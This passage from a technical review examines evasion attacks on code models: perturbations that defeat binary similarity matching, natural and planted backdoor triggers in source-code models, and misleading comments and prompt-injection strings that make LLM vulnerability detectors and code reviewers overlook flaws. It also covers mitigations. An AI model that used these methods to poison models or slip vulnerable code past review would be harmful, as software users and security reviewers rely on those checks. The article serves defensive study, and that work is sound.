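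Some rewrites made small changes within a function, such as swapping registers or replacing instructions with equivalents. Another reordered a function's basic blocks (stretches of code with no branches inside). Others added instructions that cancel each other out, added code that never runs, or disguised the function's branches and loops. The table shows recall before and after the first two kinds of change.

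| Model | Main information used | Small changes within functions | Reordered blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genius | Graph of branches and loops | 94.3% → 56.4% | 95.2% → 90.7% |
| Gemini | Graph of branches and loops | 88.6% → 55.4% | 90.5% → 85.7% |
| Asm2Vec | Instructions along possible paths | 81.9% → 73.3% | 69.8% → 68.7% |
| SAFE | Instructions | 78.2% → 50.9% | 76.2% → 69.5% |
| Trex | Instructions, with training on recorded runs | 90.5% → 83.1% | 89.7% → 86.1% |
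| BinShot | Instructions in sequence | 95.3% → 27.1% | 97.2% → 3.6% |

BinShot had the highest recall before either change and the lowest after the blocks were reordered. It doesn't use the graph of branches and loops, so it can't detect that reordered blocks still connect as before. Genius and Gemini do use the graph, and reordering reduced their recall only slightly. But when the researchers disguised the graph by routing every branch through one central switch, Genius's recall fell by 67 percentage points and Gemini's by 61, while BinShot's fell less.

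The effect of added code also depended on which features each model used. Instructions that cancel each other out had little effect on Genius and Gemini, because they left the control-flow graph intact. Unreachable code hurt both models more, since it added a block and a jump. It affected Asm2Vec the least, probably because Asm2Vec samples paths that execution could follow and so tends to skip unreachable code.

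Using several kinds of information therefore seems to help, but no model was robust to every change. Trex is arguably the most robust to the two changes in the table, since Asm2Vec recognised fewer matches to begin with. A newer design uses the network of calls between functions as context. According to *Pretraining on Call Graphs* (2026), its matching accuracy varied much less across compiler settings than that of two other models, CLAP and jTrans. Heavy inlining would be a useful further test because it alters that network.

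Most of these rewrites aren't strictly universal patterns. Reordering blocks is a fixed procedure, but it changes each function differently, as compression does with Windows malware. The inserted instructions come closer, but Uhm and colleagues generated many different sequences at random instead of testing one across all programs. They also didn't formally verify that every rewrite preserved behaviour.

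### Away from a match or towards a target

To hide a vulnerable function, an attacker only has to stop the model from matching it to the known version. Making malicious code pass for a particular harmless function is harder. Capozzi, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Lack of Robustness of Binary Function Similarity Systems*, compared these goals on eight models, using a tailored attack guided only by the models' similarity scores.

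Each test used a pool of 128 compiled functions, four versions each of 32 functions. The model returned the ten most similar to the altered function. The goal of an untargeted attack was to push the function's own four versions out of the top ten, and the goal of a targeted attack was to bring in the four versions of a chosen function. Each version moved out or in counted as a quarter of a success, and each goal had 1,000 tests.

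| Change made to the function | Own versions outside the top ten | Target's versions in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 7.1% |
| Random rewrites | 50.2% | 7.5% |
| Rewrites tailored to another model | 62.1% | 9.5% |
| Rewrites tailored to the tested model | 95.8% | 57.1% |

(The first row is an average of the paper's rates for unaltered functions.) Random rewrites hid a function about half the time but did almost nothing to make it resemble a chosen one. A target would have about an 8% chance of landing in one of ten places in a pool of 128 by luck alone. Targeted attacks using tailored rewrites also transferred poorly between models.

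The reason is partly geometric. Most matching models turn a function into a list of numbers, which is a point in a space of many dimensions, and treat nearby points as similar. In such a space, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the line towards any given point. If that point is at distance a and a random edit moves the function by s, the new distance is therefore about

√(a² + s²)

This is always larger than a. Suppose, as an invented example, that a function is at distance 1 from its match and 4 from a chosen target, and an edit moves it by 3. Its distance to the match grows to about 3.2, which may be enough to break the match, but its distance to the target also grows, to 5. Only an edit in roughly the target's direction brings the function closer to it.

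In a search, an attack's success also depends on how the other functions in the pool rank. With a pool of 128, an untargeted attack succeeds if a version of the original function lands in any of the 118 places outside the top ten, while a targeted attack has to get a version of the target into the top ten. With a pool of 512, the untargeted success rate rose to 98.3% and the targeted rate fell to 33.8%. With 1,000 functions, the targeted rate was 25.3%.

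The gap between targeted and untargeted attacks depends on the model and on how researchers define success. An earlier study, *Adversarial Attacks against Binary Similarity Systems* (Capozzi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2023), required only that a similarity score cross a threshold. Its best attacks on SAFE had fairly similar success rates, 83% for targeted attacks and 91% for untargeted ones. Uhm and colleagues used a similar test for a tailored attack on BinShot, in which functions didn't have to outrank any competitors. With at most 20 added instructions, between 61.1% and 98.3% of functions passed, depending on the target.

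The high success rates in the 2024 study also required large edits. The functions averaged about 100 instructions, and successful untargeted attacks added roughly 250. When Capozzi and colleagues penalised size heavily on three of the models, the untargeted success rate fell from 95.8% to 24.6%, not far above the 18% of matches those models missed without any attack. They also edited a representation of each function instead of producing finished programs, although they chose edits that should preserve behaviour.

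A fixed pattern could plausibly hide many functions, since even random rewrites work half the time. PELICAN's triggers also worked well on similarity models, but Capozzi and colleagues point out that PELICAN didn't test searches through a pool.

Reaching a chosen function with a fixed pattern should be much harder. A function at point x must move by t − x to reach a target at t, and that move differs for every starting function. One pattern could work for all of them only if it outweighed their original content, as universal overlays did with photographs. A label such as "integer" is an easier target because it covers many different functions, so many different moves can reach it.

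An attack may need a lot of tailoring to match a particular target. Sauger and colleagues gave each function the same arrangement of branches and loops as its target, then adjusted its mix of instructions to match. Even so, only about 40% of attempts succeeded on average across eight models. Their attack had no feedback from the models, so 40% is not an upper limit, but the result makes it unlikely that one fixed pattern would have a high success rate across many targets.

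### Telling fragility from universality

A universal pattern reveals little about shortcut features or shared directions unless its particular content matters. If a model is very fragile, meaning that it errs on almost anything unlike its training data, one arbitrary edit could cause errors on half of all programs. That edit would technically count as a universal pattern, but almost any other edit would have worked as well.

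A good control would insert several randomly chosen sequences of valid instructions, each the same length as the pattern, in the same places. Each sequence would stay fixed across all programs, as the pattern does. Researchers would then compare success rates on programs that were not used to choose the pattern. If the pattern did no better than the random sequences, the classifier's fragility would be enough to explain its success.

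PELICAN's triggers did well in a similar comparison with randomly chosen instructions. The random rewrites in the 2024 matching study suggest that fragility accounts for a large part of untargeted success but hardly any targeted success. But those rewrites differed between functions, so they don't show how well a single random edit would work on all of them.

In Bundt and colleagues' experiment, the filler rules out length and position as the cause, but not unfamiliarity, because compilers routinely put similar padding between functions. Random valid instructions would have been a stricter control. It would also help to know what share of candidate sequences worked. If most did, the models were probably just fragile. The researchers describe their search as quick, so working sequences may not be especially rare.

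Their retraining experiments offer another way to separate the two problems. Trained on programs from a single version of GCC, XDA scored 85.5% on the programs with control-flow protection. Training on more compilers and settings raised this to 92.4%, as one would expect if the model had simply lacked variety. Yet the same broadly trained model scored only 19.8% on programs containing the attack sequences. (This test drew a sequence at random from a pool for each function, so the score doesn't measure any single pattern.)

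Adding programs with plain filler to the training data raised that score to only 33.8%. Adding the attack sequences raised it to 93.8%, but the score on the programs with control-flow protection fell to 81.0%. The researchers then found new sequences of the same length that lowered the retrained model's score to 48.8%.

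## Natural triggers in source-code models

An attacker can change source code without changing its behaviour by renaming a variable. In *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*, Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019) describe an early attack of this kind, tailored to each function. Their main target was code2vec, which predicts a Java function's name from its body. With full access to the model, they looked for a new name for one variable in each function that code2vec had named correctly, and this changed the prediction 94% of the time. Forcing a particular wrong prediction was harder. Success averaged about 39% across ten chosen function names and ranged from 17% to 90%. A change made for one function generally failed on others. Chen and colleagues looked for variable names that would work on many functions.

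### One name for many functions

Chen and colleagues studied CodeBERT, CodeT5 and UniXcoder, three models pretrained on large collections of code and then fine-tuned for a particular task. They chose 12 target errors across four tasks and searched for a trigger for each error on each model, which makes 36 scenarios. Another eight scenarios used StarCoder and DeepSeek-Coder, which have about a billion parameters each, for a total of 44. All the models were trained normally on clean data.

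The search was a form of trigger inversion and required full access to the model. It kept only tokens that could form a legal name, then repeatedly swapped tokens to push more of the sample functions towards the target. It produced a single name, usually made of several word fragments, which replaced an existing name in each function. On CodeBERT, a search took about 15 minutes for defect detection and four hours or more for summarisation.

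The method uses the same trigger name in every function but chooses which existing name to replace in each one. These triggers are therefore slightly tailored, much as PELICAN's had to be fitted into each compiled function. Renaming preserves a program's behaviour only if the attacker changes every use of the name. In one published example, the trigger replaces the name of a data structure member, so the attacker would have to rename that member throughout the program.

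### Success on four tasks

Defect detection, in which a model labels a function as defective or safe, had both the highest success rates and the widest spread.

| Model | Accuracy on unaltered functions | "Safe" changed to "defective" | "Defective" changed to "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 61.3% | 18.12% | 57.18% |
| CodeT5 | 60.4% | 2.84% | 9.94% |
| UniXcoder | 65.6% | 62.30% | 73.82% |

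Each rate is presumably a share of the functions that started with the opposite verdict, although the paper's printed formula implies a share of all the tested functions. One column counts functions that the model first called safe and the other counts those it first called defective. Shares of all the tested functions could therefore add up to at most 100% for any model, but UniXcoder's rates add up to 136%.

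The rates also depend on how well the search worked. In a later comparison in the paper, the same method did worse on CodeBERT, with triggers averaging 9.26% in one direction and 32.46% in the other. CodeT5's low rates could therefore mean that the model is robust to such names or that the search missed more effective ones.

In code search, a model ranks code snippets by how well they match a query. Chen and colleagues tried to move a snippet up the ranking whenever the query contained a common word such as "file". In the six scenarios, the snippet's average position was between 23.59% and 31.56% of the way down the list. The snippets probably started near the middle, because the average returned to between 47% and 50% after the researchers retrained the models against the triggers. Even after rising, a typical snippet was still too far down for many programmers to see it. But in one example,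 renaming a variable moved an insecure snippet, with a secret key written into the code, from sixth place to second.

The other two tasks, summarisation and repair, require the model to generate text or code. In summarisation, the attack aimed to replace a word in the summary with its opposite, such as "open" with "close". In repair, it aimed to make the model produce the opposite symbol or value, such as "true" instead of "false". The attack succeeded less than 10% of the time in 28 of these 32 scenarios. The highest rate, 22.43%, was on CodeT5, which had been the hardest model to fool in defect detection. Lower rates are unsurprising here, since a generator can produce thousands of words rather than the two answers available to a detector.

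StarCoder and DeepSeek-Coder had rates between 2.58% and 10.35% on summarisation. Chen and colleagues call them large-scale models and conclude that size doesn't remove the weakness. Both are small by 2026 standards, so the results are weak evidence about the best current models.

### Detectors that are often wrong

The defect detectors misclassified 34% to 40% of unaltered functions. Their dataset, Devign, contains C functions from two open-source projects. Of these functions, 47.9% are labeled "vulnerable", so a detector that labeled every function "safe" would be right about 52% of the time. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2024) reports that a simple classifier given only each function's word counts reached 63.2% accuracy on Devign, better than CodeBERT or CodeT5.

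The labels are unreliable too. Two security researchers examined 100 Devign functions labelled vulnerable and judged that only 47 were. Across samples from three datasets, they found 151 real vulnerabilities, none of which they could confirm without seeing code outside the function. A detector that receives one function at a time often lacks the evidence it needs, so it's likely to rely on whatever else correlates with the label.

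A flipped verdict therefore does not always mean a missed flaw. As a rough illustration, suppose UniXcoder flags 100 functions, 66 of the flags match the dataset's labels, and 47% of those 66 functions (31) are really vulnerable. If a trigger removed 74 of the flags, whether or not they were right, it would hide about 23 of the 31 real vulnerabilities, and many of the other flips would correct false alarms.

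### Random names as a control

Chen and colleagues didn't test random names on defect detection, so their results don't show how many predictions a random name would have changed. A random-name attack changed code2vec's prediction 66% of the time when Yefet and colleagues allowed it as many attempts per function as their own attack.

*An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code* (2023) compared five tailored attacks and found that substituting names at random worked better than choosing names to suit the surrounding code. Although these attacks could try many names on each function instead of one fixed name, their success rate on vulnerability detection averaged only 22.62%. Arbitrary renaming alone is therefore unlikely to explain UniXcoder's much higher rates, although the two studies used partly different models.

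Rahman, Ceka and colleagues (2023) ran a more direct control, also on Devign, in *Towards Causal Deep Learning for Vulnerability Detection*. They renamed the variables in every test function, either at random or with names that were common in training functions with the opposite label and absent from those with the correct label. In a second experiment, they inserted code that never runs. The table shows F1 scores.

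| Change to the test functions | CodeBERT | UniXcoder | GraphCodeBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Random names | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Five most common names from the opposite label | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Random unused code | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Unused calls typical of the opposite label | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.47 |

Random names had almost no effect on the scores, while names linked to the opposite label lowered all of them. An unchanged F1 score doesn't prove that random names changed no predictions, since flips in opposite directions can cancel out. But the contrast is good evidence that the choice of name matters on this dataset. It also shows that an attacker may need only the training data, as Wallace and colleagues found when they took trigger words from a text dataset. The renaming was close to a universal pattern because all functions with the same label received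 names from the same short list.

Names also influence much newer systems. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NameTrap*, renamed variables and functions in unfinished Python files, then asked six coding agents, all running the open model Qwen-3.5-27B, to complete them. The agents had never written the relevant security flaw in ten attempts at each original file. With names chosen to suggest the flaw, they wrote it 31.1% of the time on average, compared with 11.8% for random names and 6.6% for neutral ones. Chang and colleagues tailored the suggestive names to each file, but random names still achieved more than a third of their success rate. A test of universal names on such agents would therefore also need random names as a control.

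### Transfer between models

Chen and colleagues tested whether triggers transfer between models on search and summarisation. In one test, they found a trigger using two of their three main models together, all fine-tuned on the same dataset, and tried it on the third. In another, they kept the model's design but moved the trigger from a copy fine-tuned on Python functions to one fine-tuned on Java functions. Triggers transferred best between models fine-tuned on the same dataset. They usually lost strength in both tests, although a few worked better on the new model than on the original.

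The stronger transfer may have causes besides shared data. Searching on two models at once should produce a more general trigger than searching on one, and the Java test changed the programming language as well as the dataset.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether triggers found on a copy of a model transfer to the original. They collected GPT-3.5's summaries of about 170,000 Java functions, trained a 350-million-parameter copy on them, and searched the copy for triggers for the four word swaps. One trigger failed even on the copy. Of the other three, one made GPT-3.5 write the target word 12% of the time, and two failed on GPT-3.5. Transfer from a copy is possible, but these results don't show that it is dependable, and GPT-3.5 is several generations old.

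Yefet and colleagues found no significant evidence that their changes transferred between models trained on the same dataset. They tailored each change to a single program, whereas a trigger that has to work on many functions may depend on patterns that more models share.

### Over-represented tokens

Chen and colleagues attribute the triggers mainly to bias in the training data. To measure it, they calculated the share of each token's occurrences that fell under the target label. If x is that share for one token, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the shares across the vocabulary, the token's score is

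z = (x − μ) / σ

A token counted as biased if its z was above 3. All six CodeBERT triggers examined, two for search and four for summarisation, contained at least one biased token, with scores from 3.42 to 17.77.

In five of the six, a biased token was simply the target word, and in the sixth it was a longer word that included it. This makes the triggers less mysterious, but it also makes it less clear that the models were at fault, because names are legitimate evidence about what code does. A person summarising a function with a misleading name might make the same mistake. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) argues that nobody should expect people or models to ignore names. Chen and colleagues reserve the term "natural backdoor" for cases in which a model relies abnormally on a feature, and they concede that the boundary isn't always clear.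 The fault is clearer in defect detection, since a variable's name can't make a function vulnerable.

The researchers then deleted tokens from the triggers one at a time. Deleting an ordinary token usually changed little, while deleting the biased token weakened the trigger much more. In one search test, deleting the biased token moved the average rank from 30.99% to 40.86%. If the snippets ranked at 50% before the trigger was added, the trigger lost about half of its effect. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the experiment removed the suspected cause and the effect shrank.

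Biased tokens alone weren't enough, however. The five highest-scoring tokens for search and summarisation did much worse than the full triggers and only slightly better than random tokens. A trigger seems to need a particular combination of tokens, which can't be identified from statistics about single tokens.

Yefet and colleagues got better results from a similar measure. For each target label, they listed the variable names most strongly associated with it in the training data, then tried the top few in every function. These names succeeded on about 28% of functions on average, compared with 39% for the tailored attack, but they beat the tailored attack on four of the ten labels. Their success ranged from 2% to 91% depending on the label, so associated names can be enough for some labels.

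Training settings made little difference. Chen and colleagues retrained CodeBERT for defect detection, changing one of seven settings each time, such as the learning rate or the number of passes through the data. Triggers from the original model still succeeded about 40% of the time against the retrained models, so they weren't specific to one training run.

The evidence does not show that only the data matters. CodeT5 and UniXcoder were trained on the same Devign functions, yet attacks succeeded 22 times as often on UniXcoder in one direction and seven times as often in the other. Unless the search was much less effective on CodeT5, the models' designs or earlier training must also have contributed. The settings test covered defect detection, while the token tests covered search and summarisation, so no task had both kinds of test.

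Associations in the training data don't explain one defect trigger well. The trigger is a name made of five words, one of which never appears in Devign and so can't have become associated with a label there. The whole name looks more like a product of optimisation than a name programmers tend to use, which weakens the distinction Chen and colleagues draw between natural triggers and universal perturbations.

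Other studies, including Rahman and colleagues' renaming experiment, support a role for shortcut features in defect detection. *Are We Learning the Right Features?* (Das, Fabiha and colleagues, 2025) tested five vulnerability detectors. Editing features unrelated to the flaw reduced the recall of graph-based detectors by up to 29%. When the researchers removed the features that made the code vulnerable, the detectors still classified it as vulnerable about 84% of the time. However, neither Chen and colleagues nor PELICAN's developers tested their explanations by retraining a model on balanced data.

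### Planted backdoors

An attacker who can tamper with the training data can create an association instead of having to find an accidental one. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi (2020), in *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code*, trained models to predict a function's name after adding functions that all had the same false name and contained a trigger, a piece of code that never runs. When these made up 1% of the training data, the models gave the false name to between 93.6% and 99.9% of test functions with the trigger, and their performance on ordinary functions barely changed. Varying the inserted code worked almost as well as repeating one piece. It was harder to make the models add a word to the correct name, because the target name then depended on the function. This attack succeeded less than 70% of the time even with 10% of the data poisoned.

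Later attacks often plant names as triggers. *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (2025) lists names and unused code as the two main kinds of trigger. In *Poison Attack and Defense on Deep Source Code Processing Models* (2022), attacks using planted names succeeded at least 99.8% of the time on defect detection, code repair and duplicate-code detection.

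When Chen and colleagues planted backdoors in their own defect detectors, the planted triggers had success rates close to 100% on all three models. Natural triggers had average success rates of 37.7% on CodeBERT, 6.4% on CodeT5 and 68.1% on UniXcoder. CodeT5 can therefore learn to depend heavily on a single name, even though the search found little sign of this after normal training.

According to *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (2026), a planted trigger must be rare in ordinary code, or harmless inputs will set it off. Natural triggers can be common, because nobody selects them for rarity. The trigger that moved the insecure snippet to second place was an ordinary variable name found in 3.66% of the Python functions in the dataset, so a programmer could easily use it by chance.

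Planted backdoors also leave a clearer trace inside the model than natural triggers do. Chen and colleagues measured how far a trigger moved CodeBERT's internal representations of 1,000 functions at each of its 12 layers. With a planted trigger, the average distance stayed below 1.1 through the seventh layer, jumped to 6.66 at the eighth and reached 7.82 at the last. With a natural trigger, it rose gradually from 0.97 to 2.82. Functions with the planted trigger formed a separate cluster in the deeper layers, while those with the natural trigger stayed mixed with unaltered ones.

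Success rates may explain part of this difference. A planted trigger changes nearly every verdict, while a natural one leaves many functions where they were, which lowers the average distance. Comparing only the functions whose verdicts changed would be fairer.

Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi used such traces to clean the training data. They scored each example by how much its internal representation stood out, deleted the highest-scoring examples and retrained the model. This often reduced the backdoor's success rate to zero or close to it. The method worked less well when few examples were poisoned. On one design with 1% poisoning, the backdoor still succeeded 88.6% of the time. Backdoors are also harder to detect when they are planted more subtly. *Transferable Backdoor Attacks for Code Models via Sharpness-Aware Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) describes fixed triggers as easy to detect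 and notes that newer attacks choose names to suit each function. Hussain, Rabin and colleagues (2023) report in *A Survey of Trojans in Neural Models of Source Code* that the same cleaning method is less successful against such attacks. The method has no poisoned examples to remove when the trigger is natural, because the association comes from ordinary code throughout the dataset.

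## Fixed comments and language models that look for vulnerabilities

Developers increasingly ask large language models to look for vulnerabilities in source code. The triggers that Chen and colleagues found worked largely through words associated with a label. A large language model also processes the meaning of comments, so a false statement about the code can influence its answer. But comments can also be legitimate evidence. For example, a function may be safe only because code in another file checks its input, and a comment may be the only sign of that check.

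Compilers ignore comments, so an attacker who submits code can write anything in them without changing what the program does. A universal pattern in this setting would be a single comment that makes a model overlook flaws in many unrelated programs.

### One comment compared with many attempts

*ALIBI* (Wu and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) compared a nearly fixed comment with tailored ones. The researchers used 125 C or C++ functions that a language model had written from descriptions of real code. Each contained a null-pointer dereference, a flaw in which a program uses a pointer that may point to nothing, usually causing a crash. Four detectors first checked the functions without added comments. The researchers then added comments to the functions that each detector had correctly flagged, and measured the share that it now classified as safe.

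| Detector | Design | Fixed comment | Tailored comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVul | Small model trained to find vulnerabilities | 10.5% (12 of 114) | 97.4% (112 of 115) |
| VulnLLM-R | Small model trained on worked analyses | 6.3% (7 of 111) | 91.2% (103 of 113) |
| Vul-RAG | GPT-4o-mini with similar past flaws for comparison | 2.6% (3 of 115) | 95.5% (106 of 111) |
| VulTrial | GPT-4o in several roles that debate each finding | 17.3% (17 of 98) | 100% (105 of 105) |

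Even the fixed comment wasn't fully universal, because the pointer name in it changed from program to program and the researchers placed it right at the flaw. A comment whose wording and placement didn't depend on the program might have done worse.

The table exaggerates the benefit of tailoring, though, because the tailored attack could try up to 60 comments on each function and needed only one success. It is fairer to compare first attempts. Across all four detectors, the fixed comment succeeded in 39 of 438 cases, or 8.9%. Tailored comments succeeded on the first attempt 14.8% to 36.9% of the time, depending on their style, and 32.0% of the time in the plain style most like the fixed comment. Tailoring therefore seems to have made success three to four times as likely, and the rest of the difference in the table came from repeated attempts.

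Chance may also have contributed. Vul-RAG flagged 111 of the unaltered functions in one test and 115 in the other, a difference of four, while the fixed comment changed three verdicts. Wu and Nita-Rotaru don't report rerunning the detectors on unaltered code as a control. Repeated attempts increase the effect of chance. If 3% of verdicts changed at random on each attempt, independently of the others, 84% would change within 60 attempts. The first-attempt rates for tailored comments are too high for chance alone to explain, but the final rates don't measure only persuasion.

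Tailored comments also worked on a second type of flaw, in which a program uses memory after releasing it, with success rates from 73.1% to 100%, but the fixed comment was tested only on null pointers. All four detectors rely on models that are small or old by late 2026 standards.

### A null result on short programs

*LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (Thornton, 2026) found that comments written in advance had almost no effect. Thornton tested eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, on 100 short programs in Python, JavaScript and Java, each with one known vulnerability. The false assurances in the comments were about the flaw in each program, so they were not universal, but Thornton didn't adjust them in response to the models' answers.

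Detection rates changed by −4 to +5 percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. The comments removed 14 detections and added 13 across the five commercial models with an ordinary prompt. Most of these changes could therefore be chance, although three models missed the vulnerability in one program when its comments were present.

The two studies differ in more than the number of attempts. Thornton's programs were mostly 15 to 60 lines long and contained the evidence a model needed. But whether a pointer can be null often depends on code elsewhere, so a model has more reason to rely on a comment and is less able to check it. Wu and Nita-Rotaru attribute their results to the detector's misplaced trust in claims it can't verify. Thornton's result is good evidence that false comments don't automatically mislead capable models, but it is weak evidence about an attacker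 who can keep trying.

### The same text in every program

There is little evidence that any single text works universally, especially one that makes an ordinary claim about the code. The largest test of a fixed text used an optimised string instead. In *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors*, Sun, Oprea and Wong (2026) searched for the string using ten vulnerable functions and one open model. They then tested six other models on 5,000 vulnerable C and C++ functions, adding the unchanged string as a comment to each function that a model had correctly flagged. The last column gives the share of those functions that the model then judged safe.

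| Model | Vulnerable functions flagged | Safe functions flagged | Success of the fixed string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 22.4% | 11.0% | 91.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.0% | 16.8% | 64.5% |
| CodeAstra | 69.1% | 70.0% | 78.6% |
| StarCoder2-15B | 99.0% | Not reported | 4.0% |
| GPT-4o | 46.0% | 36.2% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 73.6% | 54.4% | 18.3% |

The string meets the definition of a universal pattern on several of these models, and it transferred from the model used in the search to others. Random tokens of the same length succeeded 13.2% of the time, compared with 91.5% for the optimised string under the same conditions, so the string's content mattered too.

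But most of these models were poor detectors even without the string. CodeAstra flagged safe functions about as often as vulnerable ones, so changing its verdicts lost little useful information. StarCoder2 flagged nearly every vulnerable function and the string rarely changed its verdicts, but without a false-alarm rate we can't tell whether it was robust or simply flagged almost everything. Among the five models with both a detection rate and a false-alarm rate, GPT-5-mini was best at separating vulnerable functions from safe ones, and the string worked on it least often.

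Sun and colleagues also tried a fixed, unoptimised comment aimed at the format of the detector's answer, and it succeeded 55% to 99% of the time depending on the model. This is a form of prompt injection, in which a model treats text in its input as an instruction or as part of its own reply. The researchers regarded it as a separate weakness from misjudging code. Evron (2026) compared these results with Thornton's in *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* and concluded that text aimed at how a tool handles answers had more effect than text arguing that code was safe. The comparison is loose because the studies used different models, languages and programs, but the conclusion is consistent with the weak results for ALIBI's fixed comment.

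*Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) provides a better test of a plain claim, on a related task. Six language models judged whether solutions to programming exercises were correct, with and without the same two-word assurance at the top of each program. Half of the 2,000 programs were wrong. On Java programs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected 84.8% of the wrong solutions without the comment and 65.5% with it. GPT-4o's rate fell from 63.3% to 51.0%. With the comment, the two models therefore rejected about 23% and 19% fewer wrong programs, respectively.

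The assurance also made the models accept more correct programs. Claude's acceptance rate for correct Java solutions rose from 61.7% to 79.3%. The comment seems to have made the model more lenient in general, rather than hiding a particular error. A universal assurance could plausibly make vulnerability detectors somewhat more lenient too, but the models tested date from 2024 or early 2025, and judging whether an exercise is correct is a different task from finding vulnerabilities.

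Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) describes a script, found in March 2026, that was used against a working security system and contained thousands of lines of repetitive notices telling automated reviewers that it was harmless. To measure the effect, Cloudflare scattered similar notices, which didn't refer to the particular script, through 100 scripts it had already confirmed as malicious or abusive, and tested seven models. With 20 notices, the detection rate rose for four models, fell for two and stayed the same for one. The largest fall was from 90% to 67%, for a cheaper model. With 1,000 notices, all seven models had higher detection rates than with 20, apparently because so much reassurance looked suspicious.

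Cloudflare also reports that detection fell from 67.3% without comments to 53.3% when comments made up less than 1% of a file. File size probably explains much of this difference. Comments make up such a small share mainly in large files, and the models caught only 17.6% of files over 3 megabytes even before the company added any notices.

There is even less evidence about the strongest recent models. Evron planted a false safety comment in code that RepoAudit, an open-source tool, was checking with GPT-6 Astra. The tool dropped a real finding in one of three runs. This shows that such an error can still happen, but three runs are too few to estimate how often.

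### Claims outside the source file

Code-review tools often give a model information from outside the file, such as the author's name or a summary of the change. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) kept the code unchanged and varied this surrounding text. They tested eight models on three programming languages, using fixed templates for the wording of the task, the result of an earlier check and the author's reputation. By their measure, switching between reassuring and alarming versions shifted verdicts by an average of 33.2% for the task wording, 23.5% for the earlier result and 18.4% for the author's reputation.

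This is closer to a test of universal text than most work on misleading comments, because the same templates accompany different programs. However, an outside contributor doesn't normally control the task wording, so such an attacker couldn't easily exploit the largest of these effects. In a simulated review system, Shahriar and colleagues combined false information about the change with a false earlier report. In the best case for the attacker, this suppressed 97% of the vulnerabilities that a model had previously detected.

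They also found that detection and false alarms changed by similar amounts, while precision, the share of flags that are correct, stayed almost the same. As in the exercise-judging study, the text mainly changed how readily the models flagged code, without making them better or worse at telling safe code from vulnerable code.

*When AI Agrees Too Much* (2026) likewise reports that misleading descriptions of a code change can get known vulnerabilities past review. It warns that attackers can refine a description against publicly visible review settings, so its results don't show that one description would work for every change.

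### Mitigations and their cost

Wu and Nita-Rotaru tested four ways to limit the influence of comments. The simplest was an instruction not to trust the comments. Another was to have the detector analyse the code first, within the same prompt, and revise its verdict only if it found a real mistake. A third ran that first analysis separately, on a copy without comments, and gave the result to the detector. The table shows the success of tailored comments after all attempts.

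| Detector | No mitigation | Instruction | Code first, same prompt | Separate analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVul | 97.4% | 93.9% | 91.3% | 49.6% |
| VulnLLM-R | 91.2% | 93.8% | 92.9% | 0.0% |
| Vul-RAG | 95.5% | 42.3% | 48.6% | 49.5% |
| VulTrial | 100% | 99.0% | 100% | 96.2% |

The fourth mitigation used another language model to remove comments whose claims it couldn't verify from the visible code. Only 0.4% to 2.8% of attacks then succeeded, depending on the detector. These rates are promising, but the test was easier because the researchers reused comments from the earlier attack and didn't let the attacker adapt to the filter. It doesn't show how well the filter would withstand 60 attempts designed to get past it.

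*ALIBI* doesn't report how much any of these measures reduces detection on unaltered code or increases false alarms. Every function in the test contained a flaw, so a detector that called everything vulnerable would have reduced the attack's success to zero. VulnLLM-R's 0.0% attack success rate is therefore hard to judge without knowing how often the same setup flags safe code.

Instructions may work better against comments written in advance than against repeated attempts. In Thornton's tests, a warning not to trust comments cut the detections lost on the commercial models from 14 to four. In *ALIBI*, where the attacker tried repeatedly, a similar warning helped substantially only on Vul-RAG. Shahriar and colleagues found that asking models to ignore information outside the code didn't stop their attack either.

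Removing every comment would stop any attack that depends on comments reaching the model. Wu and Nita-Rotaru rejected this defense because legitimate comments can help a detector, but measurements of its effect on detection are mixed. When Sun and colleagues removed comments and preprocessor directives (instructions for preparing code for compilation), Llama 3.1 8B's correct detections rose from 1,552 to 1,685, and its false-alarm rate rose from 16.8% to 18.0%. Across five models, the false-alarm rate fell for three, by up to 6.6 percentage points, and rose slightly for two.

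Thornton advises against removing comments because doing so lowered detection on weaker models. DeepSeek Chat fell from 93.0% with misleading comments to 89.0% without comments, but its earlier advantage was within the range of chance. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 detected more without comments, although the comparison may not cover the same mix of tests. These results don't show that removing comments greatly reduces detection in general. In Cloudflare's tests, removing the notices would also have removed a useful warning sign, since many models were more likely to flag code as suspicious when it contained a lot of them.

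Thornton got the best results by giving the models findings from static analysis, which uses fixed rules to check code without running it. Detection reached 96.9%, and the models found 27 of 57 vulnerabilities they had missed before. But Thornton chose only vulnerabilities that static analysis could find, and didn't measure false alarms. In *ALIBI*, three static analysis tools together found only 13 of the 125 vulnerabilities, so their findings would have helped much less there.

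Better models won't fix every error caused by a comment. Some of the 12 open-source tools that Evron examined skip a file or suppress a warning when the code contains certain markers, so a fixed text can hide a flaw before the model evaluates it. Evron recommends reporting everything a tool skips and never closing a finding because of a comment alone. Two of the tools already had rules against relying on comments that claim code is safe.

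## Why one pattern works on many programs

One edit can change how a classifier labels many unrelated programs. This can happen for different reasons, and researchers have explained their results differently. The table compares eight cases.

| Case | What is added | Attacker's knowledge | Test inputs | Success | Explanation offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
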